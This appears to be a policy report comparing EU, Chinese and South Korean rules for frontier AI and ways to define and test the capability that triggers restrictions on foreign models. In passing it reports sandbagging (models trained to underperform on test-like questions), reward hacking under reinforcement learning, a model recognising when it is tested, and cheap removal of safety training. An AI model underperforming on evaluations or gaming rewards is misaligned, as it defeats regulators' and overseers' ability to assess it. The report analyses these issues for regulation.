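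The Commission is trying to rely less on providers. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had obtained Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for testing by 10 September. The Commission is also building secure environments to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). It can consult a panel of 60 independent experts, which recently held its first meeting, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

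Staff may be harder to find. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission also has to consider Washington's reaction. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business. Enforcement against Moonshot would carry less of that risk because the company is Chinese.

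### China's filing and security assessment

China's system is much closer to a licence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, runs the screening that Just Security cites as a precedent for American tests. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require this screening. They formally cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, but in practice the regulator has applied them to public chatbots generally.

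A developer has to go through several steps:

1. It assesses its service against a technical standard, or hires someone else to do so.
2. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, along with material such as its list of banned keywords and its test questions. Officials can then test the service themselves.
3. The national office makes the final decision and adds approved services to a public list.

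The February 2024 version of the standard lists 31 risks that the tests cover, in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and unreliability in sensitive services. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer.

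None of these tests measures dangerous ability, although the standard advised developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological weapons. A model that could carry out a cyberattack on its own might therefore pass if it handled political questions as officials wanted, while a harmless one would probably fail if it described the Tiananmen Square massacre accurately. A newer standard, in force since November 2025, still emphasizes content. MacCarthy thinks China could easily adapt the system to restrict models for safety reasons. That seems plausible, since developers already have to submit their models and officials would mainly need to add tests.

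#### Why there are no approved American models

China has approved no American model for public use, according to MacCarthy. The leading American developers officially bar users in China and so have little reason to apply, which means the lack of approvals doesn't show that American models would fail the content tests. Chinese researchers and companies have still used American models through foreign proxy services, with the authorities' tacit consent. MacCarthy reports that officials have recently become stricter and told people to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would allow American surveillance.

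Apple is an example of a foreign company that does want to enter the Chinese market. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* reports that Siri AI, which relies on a partnership with Google, is unavailable in China while Apple deals with regulatory requirements. Apple hasn't said which requirements are causing the delay, so they may involve more than the content tests.

The 2023 rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore run an American open-weight model in its own offices without filing anything. But the 2024 standard required any public service built on another company's model to use one that had already completed the filing.

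If a service breaks the rules, officials can order changes or suspend it, and they can have a foreign service blocked at the network level. The 2023 rules took effect about a month after they were published. China's October 2026 draft export rules concern technology leaving the country, so they wouldn't change the conditions for foreign models coming in.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year after the government promulgated it. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. The main capability provision applies to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. The government set that threshold by decree and added two other criteria: the system must use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of serious and widespread harm to people's lives, safety or basic rights.

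Developers of such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for accidents and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. They do the testing themselves. When the Act took effect, the ministry said no model, Korean or foreign, yet met all the criteria, so at first this part of the law had no practical effect.

A foreign company with no office in South Korea must name a domestic representative if it meets any one of these tests:

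- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year,
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year, or
- an average of at least one million daily users in South Korea over three months.

Press reports in January named OpenAI and Google as companies that met the tests for needing a representative. The tests measure the size of a company's business, not the capability of its models. A small laboratory that earned little from AI services could publish an extremely capable open-weight model without needing a representative.

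The ministry can fine a company up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for failing to name a representative, failing to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, or disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct a violation. It promised a grace period of at least a year, so it is unlikely to fine anyone before 22 January 2027. Even after that, the fine is too small to influence a large developer, which would probably care more about its reputation with Korean customers and officials.

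### How the three systems compare

Of the three, only China requires developers to get approval before a public launch. The European Union and South Korea let a model onto the market and rely mostly on the developer to test it.

| | Trigger | Tester | Sanction | Revision method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can also designate models | The provider; the Commission can run its own tests | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission amends the threshold by delegated act |
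| **China** | Offering a generative AI service to the public | The developer or a firm it hires, then the internet regulator | No approval to launch; suspension or blocking | Officials revise the rules and the technical standard |
| **South Korea** | At least 10^26 operations, plus advanced technology and serious risk | The developer, which reports to the ministry | Orders to stop or correct violations; fines of up to 30 million won after the grace period | The government amends its decree |

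## Ways to define the capability that triggers a restriction

No instrument measures how dangerous a model is, so a rule has to rely on a proxy. The main candidates are the compute used to train the model, its score on general benchmarks, its success at a specific dangerous task, and how many months it trails the frontier. The choice of proxy can determine whether a given model is restricted.

### Training compute

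A compute clause might read:

> This part applies to any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting pretraining, all later training, and the training of any model it is built on.

The last words deal with derivatives. Without them, a company could start from someone else's finished model and count only the operations it added.

Compute is a convenient trigger because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, and measuring it doesn't require a risky test. But the developer holds the records, and a foreign developer may disclose nothing. Outsiders can then estimate the figure in three ways.

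The published files of an open-weight model show how many parameters it uses for each token, but not how many tokens it was trained on. Anyone who knows both numbers can estimate the pretraining compute in the same way as for Kimi K2, at six operations per parameter per token. For example, a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token and trained on 40 trillion tokens took about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25 operations. If an outsider knows only that the model trained on between 20 and 80 trillion tokens, the estimate ranges from 2.4 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^25. The whole range is below 10^26, so the uncertainty wouldn't change the outcome under the clause above unless later training added a lot of compute.

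For a closed model, outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, doing useful work 40% of the time for 90 days, would complete about 3 × 10^25 operations. This method needs a reliable count of the chips, which a Chinese developer with smuggled or rented hardware has good reason to hide.

The last method would infer a model's training compute from its score on a capability index. The research group Epoch AI combines such an index with data on training compute to work out how much progress came from more compute and how much from better software. In principle, a regulator could reverse that calculation. But this assumes the developer is about as efficient as its competitors, which is in doubt when it may have used distillation. A regulator that already has the score would do better to use it directly.

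Distillation weakens the link between compute and ability because the compute used to train the stronger model isn't counted in the total for the model that learns from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting", borrowed from cycling, which also covers copying efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proved and training on the same specialised data. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

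Long reasoning has a similar effect. Many models can write thousands of words of working before they answer a hard question, and users can often choose how long a model works. This computation happens after training, so the training total doesn't include it. Two copies of the same weights, with identical training compute, can therefore differ a lot in what they achieve.

### The 10^26 threshold

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese technology outlet's account of figures that Anthropic released in December. In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) proposes a standards body that any company with a model above the same threshold would have to join, and Google also proposes this threshold for such a body. Thomas wrote in July that only a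 handful of models on the market exceeded it.

Anthropic's figures suggest that a threshold of 10^26 training operations is in the wrong place. The company disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train, and in many cases far fewer. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single training run above 10^26 operations.

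This is strong evidence against using 10^26 as the only trigger for foreign models. If Anthropic can build leading models below that threshold, a Chinese developer short of chips has even more reason to try. The figures come from Anthropic, which has argued since June for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. But a lower threshold would cover more of its own models, so the disclosure isn't obviously self-serving.

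Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would cover more of the models the rule is meant to restrict, but also more that it isn't. GPT-4, released in 2023, would be covered at an outside estimate of about 2 × 10^25 operations, even though much smaller models now outperform it. Kimi K2, at roughly 3 × 10^24, would still fall below the threshold. Thomas accepts that compute is an imprecise measure and wants the government agency supervising the new body to eventually replace it with a test of capability.

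### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. As a measure of capability, perplexity falls somewhere between compute and a test.

Before each token in a passage, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Testers take the probability p that it gave to the token that did come next, calculate −ln p, and average the result over the passage. This average is the model's loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7, which means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1. Testers use text that the model didn't see in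 training, and they measure the base model, which is the model as it stands after pretraining.

A government could define the trigger by how well a model predicts text, measured by loss or perplexity. On text from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI saw "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8, and that OpenAI's Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor their models, but he isn't proposing a rule on imports.

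A rule based on how well a model predicts text would first need a standard test. Developers split text into tokens differently and use different passages, so their published numbers aren't comparable. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2 on its own data, and OpenAI reports 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but this doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 predicts text three times as well. Developers can solve this problem if they cooperate. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a Microsoft executive who says that OpenAI let Microsoft use its test passages, on which the base version of Microsoft's MAI-2 model scored 0.819. Microsoft also splits text the way OpenAI does. OpenAI would be much less likely to give Moonshot a sample of its internal code, and Moonshot might not want to give the US government an unreleased base model. If a developer publishes only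 the finished model, outsiders can't measure the base model.

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit.

The most important is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. The figures in 机器之心 show how much this matters. They compare loss with a score on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index:

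| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Likewise, three successive Claude Sonnet models had the same loss, 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse. It might, for example, change how it winds down pretraining or add a second training objective, with little effect on the finished product. Customers don't choose models by their loss, so the developer would lose almost no sales.

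The third objection is that limiting only pretraining may make models less safe. Developers may respond by giving smaller base models much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's automated audits, its larger models behaved better than its smaller ones, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising when it was being tested. The objection matters less for an import rule, because a Chinese developer that also sells elsewhere might not redesign its training for access to the American market.

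In its post, OpenAI concedes that written-out reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Some evidence also suggests that loss and ability don't move together. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, but the capability index didn't speed up nearly as much.

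### General benchmarks

A benchmark clause measures the finished model, including whatever it gained from distillation and reinforcement learning:

> This part applies to any AI model that scores at least 170 on the general capability index published by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, when tested at its highest reasoning setting.

Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into a single number, which shows how a legal capability index could work. CAISI publishes no such index. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. A clause that relies on an index has to specify the test configuration, because a three-point difference could easily come from the set-up.

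A capability test is especially useful for regulating foreign models because anyone with access to a model can run it. Once the weights of a Moonshot model are public, a regulator can test it without the company's records or cooperation. If a model is hosted, the regulator can buy access like any other customer.

A single benchmark makes a poor permanent threshold, however. Understanding AI traces scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score above 93% by answering correctly. Near that ceiling, the exam can't separate a good model from an extraordinary one. Hassabis would update the assessments, perhaps quarterly at first, and replace benchmarks that have become too easy.

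The secret tests that Hassabis wants would guard against inflated scores, but a developer facing a restriction would want a low score. It could train a model to do badly on questions that look like a test, or submit a version that stops reasoning early and release an upgrade later. Kaplan considers this harder than manipulating loss, because the developer would have to either sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie. This argument is weaker for open-weight models, because a developer could publish a deliberately unfinished model and leave outsiders to complete the training.

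Even without manipulation, a score is a poor guide to particular dangers. A model might score 175 because it is excellent at mathematics and law, yet be of little help to a hacker. A small model trained only to design proteins might score very badly and still help someone develop a biological weapon.

### A specific dangerous ability

The obvious remedy is to test for the danger itself:

> This part applies to any AI model that achieves arbitrary code execution on at least five of the 41 tasks in ExploitBench after testers have disabled or bypassed the model's safeguards.

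ExploitBench is a Carnegie Mellon benchmark built from 41 recent security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which means that the attacker can run any program on the target. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks when the British and American institutes tested it in July, while the best closed models averaged 20. A clause triggered by arbitrary code execution would therefore not cover K3.

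The institutes also gave K3 a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break through. K3 completed all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. A clause covering any model that completes the attack at least once in ten attempts would have covered K3, the model at the centre of the American debate. The earlier clause would not have, though both are reasonable definitions of a dangerous cyber ability.

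For biology, a clause would probably have to be based on uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. Testers might ask one group of novices to plan a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help and another group to plan it with only a search engine. Such trials are slower and more expensive than an automated cyber test, so a regulator would be tempted to use a set of expert questions instead. But a model that answers those questions correctly may still be poor at guiding someone with no laboratory experience.

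The results of these tests usually stay with the developer or a government office, because publishing them in full could help attackers. A developer can lower a score in the same ways as on a general benchmark, and some can also do it in a way that looks innocent, by training the model to refuse. The sample clause therefore requires testers to get past the safeguards. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) conclude that an evaluation of an open-weight model provides little information about its derivatives, citing researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. Their conclusion is convincing for tests of refusals. A test of what the model can do without refusals should apply better to derivatives, though it would still understate the abilities of one that someone had trained further on writing exploits.

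#### The June 2026 executive order

The US government has already adopted a capability-based trigger for a voluntary programme. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) tells agencies to create a classified process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, then sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no compute figure or benchmark score, and its definition doesn't mention biology.

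Developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise requiring a licence to publish models, so the government couldn't use the definition to restrict imports without new authority.

It would also need rewriting. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", and that the meaning will apparently emerge from the classified process. The White House finalised its framework in August but hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A cloud company can't comply with a rule without knowing which models it covers. The vetting may also leave out foreign models, since Semafor's *The White House maintains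 a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that it would cover only the best models from American developers.

Officials could publish a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know when to expect a review, while keeping the hacking tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export rules have for decades included public technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

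### Months behind the frontier

A relative clause compares a foreign model with American ones:

> This part applies to any foreign AI model until six months after the release of the first American model with an equal or higher score on the Center's index.

The best reason for such a rule is that it would give American defenders half a year to use an equally capable model to find and fix flaws before American cloud companies could offer the foreign one. A less respectable reason is to protect American developers from cheap competition. The clause can't apply to an American model, so it would be hard to defend as equal treatment.

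A foreign model's lag in months is an imprecise measure of its capability. Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 169.9 on Anthropic's index, and Fable 5.1, released in August, scores 174.6. If these were the only American models, a foreign model that matched Fable 5 in December would be six months behind, and one that scored a few points more would be four months behind. Large jumps cause the opposite problem, because models with very different abilities can be the same number of months behind. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* argues that with Mythos Preview, Anthropic made about half a year's usual progress in two months. After a jump like that, a foreign model just above the old record is as many months behind as one that nearly equals the new record.

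A six-month lag also means a wider gap in ability than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it covers as over the two years before.

It is also unclear whether unreleased American models should count. In November, Anthropic had an unreleased model that scored 186.3, almost seven points above its best public one. Including such models would make foreign developers look further behind, but the regulator would have to rely on figures that American companies normally keep secret. If they are excluded and American developers hold models back for longer safety tests, the clock in the sample clause starts later, and foreign models stay restricted for longer even though they haven't improved.

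Foreign developers can avoid the rule by waiting. The government may want that delay for a hosted service, but Moonshot could release the weights immediately everywhere else.

### One model under four triggers

Suppose a foreign company publishes an open-weight model in December 2026 after training it with 5 × 10^25 operations. It scores 172 on the index with long reasoning and 166 at its default setting. It achieves code execution on two of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and the first American model to score 172 came out in August. The four sample clauses would treat it as follows:

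| Trigger | Sample threshold | Result | Covered? | What would reverse the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training compute** | More than 10^26 operations | 5 × 10^25 | No | A threshold of 10^25 |
| **General benchmarks** | 170 points | 172 | Yes | Testing at the default setting |
| **Dangerous ability** | 5 of 41 tasks | 2 | No | Further training on writing exploits |
| **Months behind** | Less than 6 months | About 4 months | Yes | Waiting until the end of February |

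Much of the disagreement about triggers is about which problem a restriction is meant to solve. If the government is worried about cyberattacks, the ExploitBench result is the most relevant, and restricting the model because of its general score would deprive businesses of a useful product for little benefit. If the government wants to preserve an American lead, the model's hacking ability hardly matters.

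### Combined triggers and case-by-case designation

Testing every foreign model for dangerous abilities would be expensive and mostly pointless, since developers publish thousands of small models and derivatives. A rule can use a cheap measure to decide which models to test and reserve the restriction for those that fail:

> The Center shall test any AI model that took more than 10^25 operations to train or that scores at least 160 on its index. The restriction applies if the model reaches the cyber or biology threshold. The Secretary may order a test of any other model and must give written reasons.

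Toh and Jain recommend a similar progression. They treat compute as a rough minimum, benchmarks as a better guide, and dangerous-capability tests as the evidence that should count most near the frontier. The restrictions they propose are much stricter, because they would bar anyone from publishing the weights of a frontier model.

The sample clause uses "or" so that exceeding either figure triggers testing. If a model had to exceed both, an efficient foreign model could avoid testing by staying under the compute limit. The first filter should also err toward testing too many models, because an unnecessary test wastes some money and time, whereas a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets tested. Anthropic's disclosure shows that 10^26 is a bad filter by that standard. For foreign open-weight models, a quick benchmark is probably a better filter than compute, because the regulator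 can run it without relying on the developer's claims.

The hypothetical model would go to the testers on both grounds but would not be restricted, because it completed only two of the 41 tasks. If another company then trained it on thousands of working exploits, the derivative might do much better, so the government would have a reason to test it separately.

Case-by-case designation is meant for models that the filter misses, such as a small biology model with poor general scores. The European Commission has a comparable power over models below the EU's 10^25 presumption. Thomas would also use designation against companies that had clearly organised themselves to avoid the rules, such as by splitting one large training run among subsidiaries. Officials could use the same power against a company they dislike. The sample clause reduces this risk by letting them only order a test, so a Secretary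 who singled out Moonshot would still need a failing result before restricting anything.

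## How reliably tests can place a foreign model above or below the line

Most of the public evidence on how reliably tests can place a model above or below a threshold comes from three evaluations in 2026. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own, and it tested Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Repeating the same tests would probably change the results only slightly. But a model's estimated lag behind the frontier can shift by several months if testers choose different tests or define the lag differently, which is enough to change whether a rule applies to it.

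### From test scores to months

In April, CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In the cybersecurity and software tests, the model works as an agent, using tools until it finishes the task or runs out of its computing budget. In PortBench, for example, it has to rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench and keeps its tasks private. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 Pro did badly.

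CAISI combines the scores with a method based on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together. For V4 Pro's evaluation, those results came from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. Each field gets equal weight. CAISI then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

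V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times better, so it would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. The eight-month lag comes from comparing V4 Pro with the closest American model, GPT-5, which came out about eight months earlier.

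The 95% confidence interval for V4 Pro's score extends 28 points in either direction. If GPT-5 also belongs near 800, the American frontier rose about 460 points in eight and a half months, and at that rate 28 points is roughly two weeks of progress. This narrow interval reflects only random variation in the results, not mistakes in choosing the benchmarks or running the model.

### Results for the three Chinese models

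CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, a model about six months older. In cybersecurity alone, it found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. GLM-5.2 therefore has two official lags, and a rule would have to specify which one counts.

V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored close to each other on most of the tests used in both evaluations, as the scores below show. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles from a subset of the puzzles.

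| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CTF-Archive** (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 39% | 71% |
| **PortBench** (rewriting programs) | 44% | 42% | 78% |
| **SWE-Bench Verified** (fixing software) | 74% | 75% | 81% |
| **GPQA-Diamond** (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| **OTIS-AIME** (mathematics) | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| **ARC-AGI-2** (abstract reasoning) | 46% | Not included | 79% |

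Apart from the hacking puzzles, the differences between GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are within the stated errors. If the two models were equally able, GLM-5.2 would have been about ten months behind when it came out in June, because GPT-5 was ten months old by then, but CAISI put it six months behind. GLM-5.2's better hacking probably explains some of the difference. But CAISI also changed the tests, leaving out ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and adding ExploitBench, for which it reports no V4 Pro score. It's hard to tell how much of GLM-5.2's apparent lead over V4 Pro comes from the change in tests.

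The assessment of Kimi K3 was much narrower. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights, and ran only a few cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, but the benchmark gives credit for partial progress, such as crashing the target program. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would probably be harder.

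K3's overall cyber score has a wider margin of error than other models' scores because it is based only on ExploitBench. The assessment doesn't estimate K3's lag in months, so it couldn't determine K3's status under a rule that used that measure. K3 looks much better in Moonshot's own published results, beating Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that scaling01 (2026) counts in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Both sets of results could be accurate, because a model can be excellent at ordinary programming and mediocre at writing exploits.

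### Independent estimates of the lag

Two other groups have measured the lag directly. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 short hacking tasks, from ones a data analyst could do to ones that require an expert. Each model gets five attempts per task. UK AISI also measures how far each model gets in the simulated corporate network over ten runs.

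Epoch AI used its general capability index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the best models in the world. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between each day and that date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a cyber version of the index to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

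METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. METR sometimes measures a model long after its release, or not at all, which limits how useful time horizons would be for enforcing a rule. But the software nonprofit Mozilla used METR's data to estimate an average lag for open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

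| Source | Model | What the tests measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | V4 Pro | General ability | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ability | 4 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Network attack | More than 7 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Almost 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 |
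| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | General ability | 4 |
| Tom's Hardware, citing Mozilla | Open-weight models | Length of task | 4.4 |

These estimates put the best Chinese and open-weight models some months behind the frontier, with GLM-5.2 closer to it than V4 Pro. The number of months varies, partly because the testers define the lag differently.

Kimi K2.6's measured lag depends on which earlier model it is compared with. K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 and scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November, scores 153.5. K2.6 was more than eight months behind counting from the release of GPT-5, which it roughly equals, but five months behind counting from when Gemini 3 Pro passed that level. CAISI's comparisons resemble the first method and Epoch AI's resemble the second, so the eight months for V4 Pro and Epoch AI's average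 of four are less contradictory than they look.

All these figures also depend on release dates. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that Zhipu probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. If so, the figures understate how far behind Zhipu is technically, though they may still suit a rule meant to give American defenders a head start.

### Why the measurements go wrong

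#### Test questions seen in training

A model does better on questions it saw in training, and public benchmarks are widely available online. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old, while CAISI placed it six months further behind. V4 Pro did especially badly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public. It also did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public, so exposure to test questions in training can't fully explain the gap. DeepSeek chose which results to publish and may have left out its model's weak subjects.

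Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers tune harder for the public ones, so it thinks its four-month estimate may be too low. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Zvi treats open-weight models' benchmark scores as a ceiling on how good they are.

Old tests can also become too easy, as MMLU did. V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 all scored at least 95% on every mathematics test, and these tests had a fifth of the weight in V4 Pro's evaluation. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using one set for all models is a mistake. That is probably right, but replacing tests makes it harder to compare new models with old ones, as happened with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

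#### Weak elicitation

Testers can also fail to get a model's best performance. Scores were 5 to 10% higher when CAISI used a prompt that Zhipu recommends for mathematics. A gain of this size matters more near the top of a test, where going from 88% to 95.5% almost triples the odds of a correct answer. That is worth about 180 points on CAISI's scale, or more than three months of American progress at the pace above. The effect on the overall score would be much smaller, because mathematics is only one of the fields tested.

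CAISI checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' own results, to catch mistakes in its set-up. This check wouldn't reveal a better method that the developer had also missed. UK AISI says it made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly. A model may also perform below its ability in a test without the tester noticing.

#### The computing budget

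An agent can keep working as long as someone pays, so its score depends on when the tester stops it. CAISI allowed about a million tokens for each hacking puzzle, while UK AISI allowed 2.5 million for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each attack on the network. Larger budgets don't necessarily change how a model ranks against others. When UK AISI raised the limit on its short tasks to 50 million tokens and used a larger set of tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American models.

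Setting the budget in dollars might change the comparison more. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could try V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.5. The extra attempts wouldn't help if V4 Pro got stuck at the same step every time, but they could help a lot if its failures were mostly due to chance.

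Luck matters when a test has few attempts. Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten runs. If its true success rate is 10%, ten new runs would all fail about 35% of the time. A clause covering any model that succeeds at least once in ten attempts could restrict K3 one week and clear it the next, with no change to the model. The clause would also have about a 40% chance of covering a model whose true success rate is only 5%.

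#### Surrounding software

An agent needs software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. Better software can make the same model more capable. CAISI thinks its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' because of differences in this software, the prompts and the token budget.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own evaluation, with a stated error of 0.9 points, and 24% in the joint assessment published six days later. Neither document explains the 2.6-point difference, which is small but almost three times the stated error. With a legal threshold of 23%, the model would have been below the line in the first evaluation and above it in the second.

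#### Changes after release

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that Zhipu's service, or another company's, might give different results. It used a compressed copy of the model because Zhipu seems to serve that version to its own users. A hosting company might compress the model further, add filters or switch to a new version. A rule for hosted models would therefore need to specify which version passed and which changes require a new test.

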